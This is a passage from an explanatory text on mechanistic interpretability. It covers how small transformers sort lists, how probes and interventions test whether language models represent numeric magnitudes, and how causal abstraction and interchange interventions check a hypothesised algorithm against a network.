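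Gatmiry and colleagues found the same weakness in their transformers. Each one handled gaps between numbers up to some size and failed abruptly above it. The limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists, in which the numbers are closer together. Among networks trained on short lists, those that relied on one attention layer could not reliably sort runs of consecutive numbers. After training on lists of 32 numbers from a range of 256, they got 89% of the outputs right on such runs, and after training on lists of 64 they got all of them right. The procedure does not depend on gap size, so these failures come from how the network approximates it.

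### How spacing changes the solution

If the sorted list contains 10, 12, 15 and the current number is 10, the head must attend more to 12 than to 15. If the score falls by 1 per unit, 12 gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention as 15. If the score falls by 0.2 per unit, 12 gets only 1.8 times as much. Closely spaced lists therefore require steeper slopes. But a large total fall in score across a block of numbers requires large weights, which are discouraged by weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights. A shorter block can have a steeper slope for the same total fall.

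On this basis, Urdshals and Urdshals expected closer spacing to produce more and smaller blocks, and their measurements fit. When they multiplied the mean gap in the training lists by the slope (scaled to the overall size of the weights), the product stayed near 0.5 while the mean gap varied by about a factor of ten. Lists of twenty numbers produced more blocks, whereas extending the range to about 200 numbers made the blocks larger without changing how many there were. These results are correlations across trained networks. Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the slopes directly to see whether a network then became better at different gaps.

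Spacing also determines whether the heads split the range at all. In one series of experiments, Urdshals and Urdshals kept the mean gap near 5 and changed only how much the gaps varied. In another, they filtered out widely spaced lists. All the networks in this table sort ten numbers from 0 to 50:

| Training gaps | Mean gap | Variance | Usual solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | One-head sorting |
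| Between 2 and 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One-head sorting |
| Between 2 and 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy-suppression |
| Between 2 and 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Between 2 and 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Random lists | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Strongly filtered | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| Moderately filtered | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy-suppression |
| Lightly filtered | 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary-splitting |

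In one-head sorting, one head does the sorting, and the values in the other's tables are smaller by orders of magnitude. In copy-suppression, both heads attend to the same numbers, but one has a negative OV diagonal and so lowers the logits of the numbers that the other copies. As variance increases at a similar mean gap, the solution changes from one-head sorting to copy-suppression and then to vocabulary-splitting. Variance alone doesn't determine the solution, since a variance of 3.9 goes with one-head sorting at a mean gap of 4.8 and with vocabulary-splitting at 2.7. Urdshals and Urdshals assigned the labels by looking at the heat maps, and where different random starts gave different solutions, they reported the most common one.

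When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, the loss rose slightly, and the output probabilities became more spread out. The head therefore makes the network a little more confident, even though its negative diagonal suppresses the right answer. Similar heads in the language model GPT-2 appear to reduce overconfidence instead. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy-suppression raises or lowers confidence to match the network's accuracy.

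Networks trained on the same data for the same task can also learn different solutions. Some of the two-layer transformers studied by Gatmiry and colleagues sorted with the first attention layer alone, while others needed both. When the two layers had equally large starting weights, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised that share to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. All these networks sorted lists of the training length, but only those that used both layers could sort much longer lists.

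In the networks that use both layers, the first layer seems to supply an upper limit, and the second seems to search between the current number and that limit. The researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number and recorded where the second layer then attended most. This was usually between the current number and the chosen one, except when the two were very close. The pattern applies to networks with one head per layer. With two heads per layer, the networks sorted longer lists whether or not they used the second layer.

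### Sorting with duplicates

The rule "output the smallest number larger than the last one" can never produce the same number twice, so a network trained to sort lists with repeats must do something else. In January 2023, Qi and Zhong compared transformers trained on lists with and without repeats, each with one layer, one head and about 15,000 weights.

Their network for lists without repeats sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 14. Its tables show the familiar procedure, in which the network attends to larger numbers, more strongly to the smaller ones among them, and copies what it attends to. Only 3,003 sets of ten numbers are possible, and the network saw each one about 1,700 times on average during training, so the previous example's argument against memorisation doesn't apply here. Qi and Zhong found that the network sorts all 3,003 sets correctly, but this is little evidence of how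 it sorts them.

The QK table hints at memorisation. For a current number q, it scores q itself higher than q + 6, although q + 6 can be the right answer. A gap of 6 occurs in only nine of the sets, such as [0, 6, 7, …, 14]. Qi and Zhong think that the network gets these right because all of them were in its training data. The general procedure therefore describes the tables well, but it probably doesn't fully explain the perfect score.

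A second network takes up to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed, and produces every position of the sorted list at once. It can't use its previous output, because there isn't one. Qi and Zhong found that it computes a curve for each position k, numbered from 0, and outputs the value where the curve peaks:

$$f_k(x) = (k+\tfrac12)x + \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x).$$

Here the $a_i$ are the numbers in the list. From x to x + 1, the curve changes by k + ½ minus the number of listed values less than or equal to x. It therefore rises until more than k values are less than or equal to x, and then it falls. For [5, 3, 5] and k = 1, the curve is 4.5 at 3, 5 at 4, 5.5 at 5 and 4 at 6. It peaks at 5, which is the second number in the sorted list. This is a form of counting, and it needs no tie-break for duplicates.

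The weights match the formula well. Each number's row in the OV table is a curve that peaks at that number, and the head attends about equally to every number from 0 to 8, so the curves add together. The term (k + ½)x comes from a marker at the start of the input, which gets more attention at later positions. The exceptions are that 9 gets less attention than the other numbers, and that for the first position the head instead attends more to small numbers.

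In a million further tests, Qi and Zhong found two lists that the network sorted wrongly. On [9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9], it put 5 in second place instead of 9. In the formula, the ideal curve for that position rises by only half a unit per step from 0 to 9, so small errors in the weights could move its peak and cause this error.

A third network sorted lists of ten numbers with repeats, outputting one number at a time with access to its earlier outputs. It sorted 98.6% of random lists correctly, which was worse than the second network. Its QK table shows nearly equal attention for 0 to 4, as in the peak rule, and a preference for larger numbers among 5 to 9, as in the selection procedure. Qi and Zhong suspect that the network mixes the two but aren't certain. In support of this, they found that accuracy rose to 100% when they prevented the network from using its previous output. The selection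 procedure seems easy to start learning but hard to repair once duplicates appear.

### Is it selection sort?

"Selection sort" fairly describes the outputs of the network trained on distinct numbers. The network repeatedly outputs the smallest remaining number, and its tables imply that each output depends on the previous one. This is easy to test because the previous output is a token in the input. In the list traced above, one could replace the 4 after SEP with 8. A network that selects should then output 14, the next listed number above 8, while a network using the peak rule should output 6, the second number in the sorted list.

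The name is a worse fit for what happens within each step. Unlike textbook selection, the transformer scores all the numbers at once and removes nothing from the list. It sometimes attends to the wrong number and relies on the OV circuit to correct the result. Textbook selection, unlike the transformer, also works equally well for gaps of 1 and 40. A given transformer's procedure may have no textbook name. For example, *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that transformers can approximately sort lists of any length by a mechanism fundamentally unlike discrete sorting algorithms.

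In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded small transformers for sorting six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours, the moves that bubble sort allows. The transformers' attention scores roughly followed the order of the numbers, and the researchers proposed that the transformers swap the neighbours whose scores differ most. Among accurate transformers, this rule predicted only 76% to 77% of the swaps. An unsorted list often has several useful swaps, so a transformer can sort perfectly while departing from the rule on about a quarter of its moves.

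Huang, Bakalova and colleagues apply a stricter standard in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). They approximate layer normalisation with a linear operation and rewrite the transformer as a long program in a variant of RASP. They then delete the parts that have little effect and try to replace learned tables with simple ones. They accept the short program if it matches the network's answer at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. This often succeeded for networks that could handle inputs longer than their training examples, but failed for the others.

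For the sorting transformer, the simplest such replacement would be an OV table with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This would remove the correction for close triples, so the network would missort some lists that it now sorts correctly. The number of errors would have to be measured, and the network might still pass a 90% threshold. But a claim about the mechanism should include the correction. On lists spaced like those in training, the network attends to a few numbers just above its last output, and the OV circuit favours the smallest of them.

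## Checking whether a network represents the magnitudes it compares

The list-sorting transformer's QK table has 51 similar rows, in which the highest scores usually go to the numbers just above the current one. This pattern doesn't show that the network represents how large each number is, because it receives each number as a token with no size attached. Suppose we squared every number in the training lists, so that 7 became 49 and 50 became 2,500, but kept each number's old token. The order would stay the same, so the network would receive exactly the same training data and learn the same weights. The weights can therefore reflect only the numbers' order and how many places apart they are in it, not their sizes.

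Some networks, such as ARC's two-unit network, receive numbers as activations, so their inputs already encode the numbers' sizes. A language model receives tokens instead, but it could learn sizes from the prices, measurements and sums in its training text. Whether it learns them and whether it uses them to compare numbers are separate questions.

### Four ways to get a comparison right

Suppose a language model must name the larger of two different whole numbers below 1,000. It could have memorised the answer for each of the 499,500 possible pairs. To test for this in a small network, researchers can withhold some pairs from training, such as 310 and 640, while keeping both numbers in other pairs. A network that had only memorised answers would have none stored for the withheld pairs. This test is harder to run on a language model because researchers rarely know which comparisons its training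 text contained.

A network that compares numbers correctly could still have learned only their order. Unevenly spaced numbers help distinguish order from size. If the only numbers are 1, 2, 3, 100 and 1,000, a network that stores only ranks need not place 3 and 100 further apart than 1 and 2. One can measure the distances between its internal states, or test it on a question that can't be answered from order alone, such as whether 3 is closer to 1 or to 100.

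A digit rule compares the lengths of two numbers, then their digits from left to right until two differ. This is correct for all whole numbers, and it needs no single quantity that stands for 580. The usual test is mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, where the digits don't line up by place. Some language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to a comparison of the last tokens, 11 and 9. That explanation is plausible, but the survey does not test it.

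A test from psychology, which needs no change of notation, uses pairs of numbers that are equally far apart. The numbers 42 and 57 are 15 apart, and so are 47 and 62, but in the second pair the smaller number has the larger units digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites experiments in which such conflicts between tens and units affected people's comparisons, which suggests that people process the two digits separately. The two pairs should be about equally hard for a model that compares the magnitudes of whole numbers.

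Success on mixed notation doesn't prove that a model uses sizes, since it could convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and then apply the digit rule. The most direct test is to find a direction in the activations that tracks size and push a number along it. If the model is comparing 47 with 52 and we raise the internal size of 47 step by step, its answer should switch when that size passes 52. Equally large pushes in random directions should not have this effect. (A later section covers a direction of this kind in the Max-of-K transformer.)

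### What a magnitude probe can show

To train a magnitude probe, researchers run a model on many texts that contain numbers and record the activations at each number's position. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for the number $x_i$, a linear probe predicts $w\cdot h_i + b$. A fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\log_2 x_i - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

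where the last term discourages large weights. The logarithm puts small and large numbers on the same footing: an error of 0.03 means being about 2% out, whether the number is 20 or 20 million. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for, so a perfect fit scores 1.

A probe can fit its training data perfectly without showing that a network represents magnitude. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained a probe on 26 numbers in models that have 4,096 activations at each position. That gives 26 equations with more than 4,000 unknowns, which almost always have an exact solution. For example, suppose three numbers have the internal states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe with weights 1, 10 and 100 maps them to 1, 10 and 100, and one with weights 7, 2 and 5 maps them just as exactly to 7, 2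 and 5. Cacioli's probe scored 1.0 at every layer, and Cacioli acknowledges that this reflects the number of dimensions. A probe is informative only if it predicts numbers that were absent from its training data.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. If one activation holds the tens digit of a two-digit number and another holds the units digit, a linear probe with weights 10 and 1 recovers the number exactly, although the network may never combine the two digits.

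Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found a real example. Their models process one digit at a time, so after the 7 in 5678 a probe can read the partial number 567. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activations at the 7 with those from a prompt where the first number was 9999. The model answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so the replacement changed only one digit rather than the whole partial number. Probes could also read each number at every later position in the prompt. But replacing the activations at positions without a number had almost no effect, except at the very end, where the model seems to store its result.

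A probe can also do part of the computation itself. If log a lies along one direction and log b along another, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and identify the larger number before the network has compared them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, checked for a similar problem in three-digit addition. Their probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy on a set of problems, about half of which the model got wrong. These probes succeeded only in deep layers, although other probes could read both input numbers almost perfectly at layer 5. If the probes for the sum had been doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too.

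### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes an early attempt to find out whether a language model uses the sizes of numbers. The researchers gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that began in 1732 and lasted "to the year 17", and examined its predictions for the next two digits. For this example, the score was the total probability of end years above 32 minus the total probability of 32 and below. The score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

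Hanna and colleagues traced the behaviour to a few attention heads and the ReLU-like units in the last four layers. The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the units then raise the logits of later years. To test this account, they fed the rest of the model a sentence whose start year ended in 01, which should make the model favour almost any year. The score fell only to 72.7%. When they fed that sentence to the identified parts instead, the score fell to −36.6%.

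Each unit favours some end years over others, and the start year controls only how strongly it does so. No single unit computes greater-than, but the ten most important units in one layer add up to roughly the right pattern.

A two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states shows the start years in order along a curve, but this apparent representation of size explains little of the model's behaviour. Removing the plotted dimensions barely changed the score, and erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered it only to 64.7%.

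Results on other prompts are also evidence against a general representation of magnitude. The same parts of the model work on price ranges, but they are also active when the prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started. The model then predicts a start year later than the end year. It completes "1732 is smaller than 17" by repeating 32. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out a lookup table that stores the later years for each start year, which would be small because the experiment used only 97 start years. The evidence fits a stored order of two-digit years at least as well as it fits a representation of their sizes.

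### Readable sizes and wrong answers

Larger models compare ordinary whole numbers easily, so *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. One kind of probe estimated the size of each number. In Mistral-7B, its median error was about 2.3% on the test questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Another probe, applied at the end of the question, predicted which number was larger. The table compares this probe with the models' own answers, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on 8,000 such comparisons.

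| Model | Own answers | Probe | Own answers, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
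| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The large gap between the first two columns is partly due to the set-up. The prompt contained one worked example, in which the second number was larger, and Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the example, Llama-2 always chose the first. Its score of about 50% therefore reflects imitation of the example more than its ability to compare numbers. The probe also learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model had seen one. Fine-tuning on the same comparisons closed most of the gap. Without fine-tuning, these models stayed near chance on numbers within about 7% of each other, even with five examples in the prompt.

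The size probes transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained on both scored above 0.998 on both. So one direction tracks size in both notations, but a probe trained on only one notation doesn't find it. The model may use that shared direction, or the fitting procedure may have combined two separate codes to produce it, much as you can get a two-digit number by multiplying its digits by 10 and 1 and adding the results.

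The comparison probe may be reading a comparison the model has already made, or it may be comparing the two sizes itself. Subtracting the sizes that the first probe reads works badly for close numbers, and is no better than chance when they are within about 15%. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better than this on close pairs, and also better than a probe trained at the same position to read the ratio of the two numbers. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these four models probably do make the comparison internally. The results on close pairs are more persuasive than the overall accuracy, because a probe that merely subtracted two noisy sizes should do badly on them.

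The last column reports a test of whether better internal comparisons lead to better answers. During fine-tuning, Yuchi and colleagues added the comparison probe's error to the training loss, so that training also favoured activations that let a probe identify the larger number. Accuracy rose in six of the seven models. Adding the size probe's error instead brought no improvement, perhaps because that probe was already accurate. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that "probing reveals representation, not usage", and this experiment can't establish what the original model used because it changes what a model learns.

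### Where size is clearest and where it matters

Before intervening on the activations, Cacioli measured the distances between the models' internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Even spacing would put 100 and 200 ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, while logarithmic spacing would make the two distances equal. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was clearest, logarithmic spacing accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, and even spacing for 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fit better at every layer in the second half of both Llama and Mistral-7B.

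Cacioli then gave the models pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", pushed their activations along the size direction and recorded how much the probability of each answer changed. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is fairly weak, this push had 4.07 times the effect of a push in a random direction, and stronger pushes had larger effects. At layer 23, where the pattern is clearest, the ratio was only 1.22.

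The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. In Mistral, the ratios were 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at the layer with the clearest pattern, although the effect at the later layer was much smaller in absolute terms. Even at Llama's layer 5, the average change in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. The size direction came from the probe that was guaranteed to fit perfectly. Cacioli checked that it roughly agreed with the main direction in which the 26 states vary, but many other directions would have fitted the numbers equally well. This was also a follow-up analysis, done after the planned test on pairs of ordinary numerals failed. The models were already almost always right on those pairs, so a push could change little.

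Timing could explain much of the result. The model may have finished the comparison by layer 23 of 32, so changing the sizes there would be too late to affect the answer. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when Mistral added numbers. Replacing the activations at the input numbers strongly affected its answer before layer 14 but not after layer 20. The clear pattern in the late layers could still serve some other purpose, such as predicting later text, as Cacioli suggests. A direct test would intervene at every layer and position to find where the effect stops.

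The study gives a second reason for caution about geometry. Both models placed durations and distances on an orderly logarithmic scale, but performed at chance when asked which of two was greater. The questions mixed units, and the models' internal states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes. Cacioli had planned to switch to single units if this happened, but did not run that version.

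### Linear, logarithmic, digit-wise or periodic

Researchers have described the internal code for numbers in at least four ways, which make different predictions for a number such as 375:

| Code | What the activations hold for 375 | A consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A quantity proportional to 375 | 375 to 376 is as large a step as 5 to 6 |
| Logarithmic | log₂ 375, or about 8.55 | 100 to 200 is as large a step as 10 to 20 |
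| Digit-wise | 3, 7 and 5, each as a point on its own circle | Turning the 7 halfway round its circle gives 325 |
| Periodic | Positions on circles that repeat at fixed intervals | 375 and 385 coincide on the circle that repeats every 10 |

The dispute over whether models encode numbers linearly or logarithmically is partly about what "linearly" means. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models encode numbers linearly, but they meant that a linear probe can read the value, not that the values are evenly spaced. They trained all their probes to predict log₂ x. Cacioli mistakenly presents their result as support for even spacing.

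AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, note that a logarithm looks nearly straight over a short range. On a logarithmic scale, 55 lies 52% of the way from 50 to 60, while 500 lies 90% of the way from 1 to 1,000. An experiment on two-digit years might therefore miss a curve that is obvious over larger ranges.

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested order and spacing separately. To measure spacing, they took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten, projected the models' internal states for those numbers onto a single line, and estimated the factor by which the gap between groups grows from one power to the next. The factor is 10 if the spacing is linear and 1 if it is logarithmic. It was between 0.5 and 1.4 in all six models on the line along which the states varied most, but higher on a line fitted to predict the numbers' values. For Mistral-7B, it was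 1.05 on the first line and about 15 on the second, so whether the spacing looks logarithmic depends largely on the choice of line.

The control experiment in the same paper also counts against the logarithmic account. AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings formed a line with nearly the same order and compression as the numbers, although this line captured only half as much of the variation as the line for numbers. Some of the apparent representation of size may therefore reflect the length of the written number.

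Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue for the digit-wise code. They trained probes to place each digit d at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right),$$

so that 9 is next to 0. On numbers held out from training, these probes recovered every digit in about 91% of cases. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was exactly right in under 1%. That is a harsh standard, because a probe that was always 2% out would almost never give the exact number but could still tell 400 from 700.

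A model's errors are better evidence. Levy and Geva asked Llama-3-8B to compare numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If the model compared noisy estimates of the numbers' sizes, it should have done much better when the hundreds differed. In a separate test, Levy and Geva rotated the model's representation of one digit halfway around its circle, which should change 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of its outputs were close to it. A similar intervention on a linear size direction succeeded in under 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably has other sources for the same information.

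Probes also provide evidence for a periodic code. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves read numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several models, but not of OLMo 2 32B. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that such probes did as well as or better than the alternatives across the layers of six models. In networks trained only on addition, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that how numbers are split into tokens determines whether a periodic code appears. The section on addition networks explains why such a code suits addition.

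These codes overlap mathematically. The position of 375 on a circle that repeats every 10 depends only on its last digit, so this circle is also the digit-wise code for the units. A circle with a long period can also encode order. If it repeats every 2,000, the numbers from 0 to 999 cover half the circumference, and the cosine of their angle falls steadily from 1 to almost −1. One direction in the activations would then track size, even though the full code is periodic.

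Cacioli suggests that the findings are different views of the same states. On this account, the overall distances are logarithmic, linear probes work because the curve is smooth, and digit structure is real but secondary. The first two points are convincing. The third is weaker, because Cacioli measured how far distances depend on how many digits a number has, whereas Levy and Geva's code represents the digits themselves. Also, 16 of the 26 numbers end in 0, so the set could hardly reveal a pattern that repeats every 10.

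Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, offer a different reconciliation, in which a model holds several codes and each task uses the part it needs. They studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The states for the numbers lie on a curved surface, but changing them along a single direction is enough to change the answer. The comparison then takes four steps:

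1. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second.
2. The two sizes add together along nearly perpendicular directions, $v_1f_1(y_1) + v_2f_2(y_2)$, so each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane.
3. Six important units in layer 14 respond to particular regions of the plane. Some of them compare the numbers within a limited range.
4. Six more in layer 15 combine these results into a signal for which number is larger.

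When Hindupur and colleagues froze these 12 units, changes on the plane had much less effect on the answer. The signal records which position holds the larger number, not the number's value. In the paper's example, activations from the pair (60, 10) make the model answer 3 when its prompt contains (3, 10), because they indicate that the first number is larger.

A linear probe could read the right answer from the plane in the second step, before the units have compared anything. This is an example, in a real model, of the problem described earlier, in which the probe does the comparison itself.

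The experiment comes closest to showing that a language model compares sizes, but every pair differed in its first digit, so a model could always find the larger number by comparing first digits alone. Pairs such as 71 and 78 would test whether the direction tracks the whole number. Hindupur and colleagues also point out that they showed the direction is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary for producing it.

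### When "understands" would be justified

Saying that a model understands the sizes it compares suggests that it can use the same quantities for other purposes, which is a stronger claim than that a size direction affects one kind of answer. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) propose that understanding arises when a model adapts a shared structure of relations between numbers to different tasks. They found that representations of the numbers 1 to 9 keep much the same arrangement in sentences about quantity, comparison and arithmetic. The representations for different tasks lie along different directions, but a linear map usually converts one task's representations into another's fairly well. The study covers only nine numbers, and because it includes no interventions, it can't show that a model uses the shared arrangement.

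The evidence would be stronger if a direction in the network's activations that was found to represent size in one notation also predicted sizes in another without retraining. Increasing one number's represented size along that direction should switch the answers to both "which is larger?" and "which is smaller?" when it passes the other number's size. It should also affect answers to questions that depend on distance, such as which of two numbers is closer to 50. These results should hold even for numbers that share a first digit.

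No model discussed here has passed all these tests. GPT-2 small fails on "smaller than", and the probes of Yuchi and colleagues transfer poorly between notations. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found a similar problem with measurement units when they asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A model with a common scale would compare 1.1 m with 1.2 m, but two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, best predicted Qwen3-4B's preferences. Among close pairs of lengths, these cues accounted for 76% of the variation in preference, while the true difference in length accounted for 2%. Intervening on the converted lengths had some effect on the answers, but intervening on the two cues steered them better.

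Qwen3-4B was still accurate when the lengths were far apart, because the cues then usually favour the right answer. Someone who saw only those results might say that the model "understands" length, and would wrongly expect it to do as well on 110 cm and 1.2 m. The word "understands" is useful to the extent that it helps people predict how the model will do on untested cases. If they mean only that pushing activations in one direction changes the answers on certain pairs, it is clearer to say that and name the pairs.

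## Testing the hypothesis by changing activations

Pushing a number's activations along a size direction tests one quantity at a time. A hypothesized algorithm usually has several quantities that depend on one another in specific ways, so a full test must check that changing any of them in the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. Causal abstraction is a way to state this requirement exactly.

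### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theory treats the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. In the algorithm, a variable might be "the larger of the first two numbers", and in the network the variables are activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the link between the two models an alignment. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a map that translates their values into the variable's value. The comparison ignores any activations left over.

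An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If L is the network, H is the algorithm and τ is the translation, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

$$\tau\big(L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every intervention that the alignment can translate. The left side changes some activations, runs the network and translates the result. The right side makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and runs that. An ordinary accuracy test covers only the case with no intervention.

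In practice, researchers run the network on a donor input, copy the chosen activations into a run on a base input, and compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* showed that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when corresponding swaps always have the same effect in both. Researchers don't need a separate decoder, because the donor activations stand for whatever value the algorithm's variable has on the donor input. If two inputs produce the same activations but the variable has a different value on each, the hypothesis has already failed.

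### An interchange on three numbers

Suppose a hand-built network finds the largest of three positive numbers a, b and c:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad v = b, \qquad \text{output} = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - c).$$

The hypothesis is that the network finds the larger of a and b, holds it in u and v together, and then compares it with c. On the base input (3, 5, 4), u is 0, v is 5 and the output is 5. On the donor input (7, 2, 9), u is 5 and v is 2, which add up to 7, the larger of the first two numbers. Copying both activations into the base run gives an output of 4 + ReLU(7 − 4) = 7. The algorithm also gives 7, the larger of 7 and 4, so the swap scores 1.

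| Base | Donor | Activations copied | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 4) | (7, 2, 9) | u and v | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| (3, 5, 4) | (7, 2, 9) | u only | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| (3, 5, 4) | (7, 2, 9) | v only | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 5, 12) | (7, 2, 9) | u only | 12 | 12 | 1 |

How much a swap reveals depends on the inputs. The donor's largest number is 9, so if u and v had held the final answer instead of the intermediate one, the first swap would have produced 9. In the last row, the alignment is wrong but still scores 1, because c is so large that nothing in u or v can affect the output. An interchange accuracy means little without knowing how a swap that changes nothing would score. If all the numbers are random, such a swap would match the prediction 20% of the time, whenever c is larger than the first two numbers of both inputs.

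Interchanges can also show whether units hold a size or only a yes-or-no answer, which the ablation of ARC's two-unit network could not. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers as half the sum of three units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂. They then merge the first two units into one variable that records only which number is larger, and present the result as an abstraction of the network. This simplified algorithm gives the right answer on every ordinary input but fails an interchange. On (5, 3) the first two units hold 2 and 0, and on (8, 1) they hold 7 and 0. In the simplified algorithm, both pairs mean "the first number is larger", so copying the second pair into the first run should leave the output at 5. The network outputs (7 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7.5, because the units hold the difference between the numbers and the output depends on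 it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it replaces | What it measures | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's activations, with zeros, an average or values from a random input | How far performance falls | To find which components matter |
| Activation patching | Activations on one input, with those from a contrasting input | How far the output moves towards the other answer | To find where a difference between two inputs has its effect |
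| Interchange intervention | The activations that stand for one variable | How often the output matches the algorithm's prediction | To test a stated variable at a stated place |
| Distributed alignment search | Directions in the activations, which a training procedure finds | The same, for the best directions found | When the layer is known but the directions are not |
| Causal scrubbing | All activations that should be exchangeable if the hypothesis is true | How much performance survives | To score an account of the whole mechanism |

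Many researchers use "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but one can patch activations without an algorithm in mind. This makes patching useful for finding a hypothesis but weaker than interchange intervention for testing one.

The result of even the simplest of these methods, ablation, depends on which values replace the original activations. Suppose we ablate u and v together in the three-number network, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10. If we set both to zero, the network always outputs c and is right 33% of the time. If we set them to their averages, it outputs c or 6.67, whichever is larger, and is right 23% of the time. If we set them to their values on a random input, it is right 20% of the time. Ablation scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of ablation.

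The best-justified way to test the claim that a component carries no relevant information is to replace its activations with those it produces on random inputs. This keeps the activations in their usual range and breaks only their link to the current input. Setting them to zero instead tests whether the network works without the component. The network may fail that test even if the component's activations never vary in a useful way, because a later layer may depend on their typical value.

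### Learning where a variable lies

In the three-number example we knew that u and v belonged together. In a trained network, a variable may lie along a direction that involves hundreds of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with two units that compute whether p and q are both 1:

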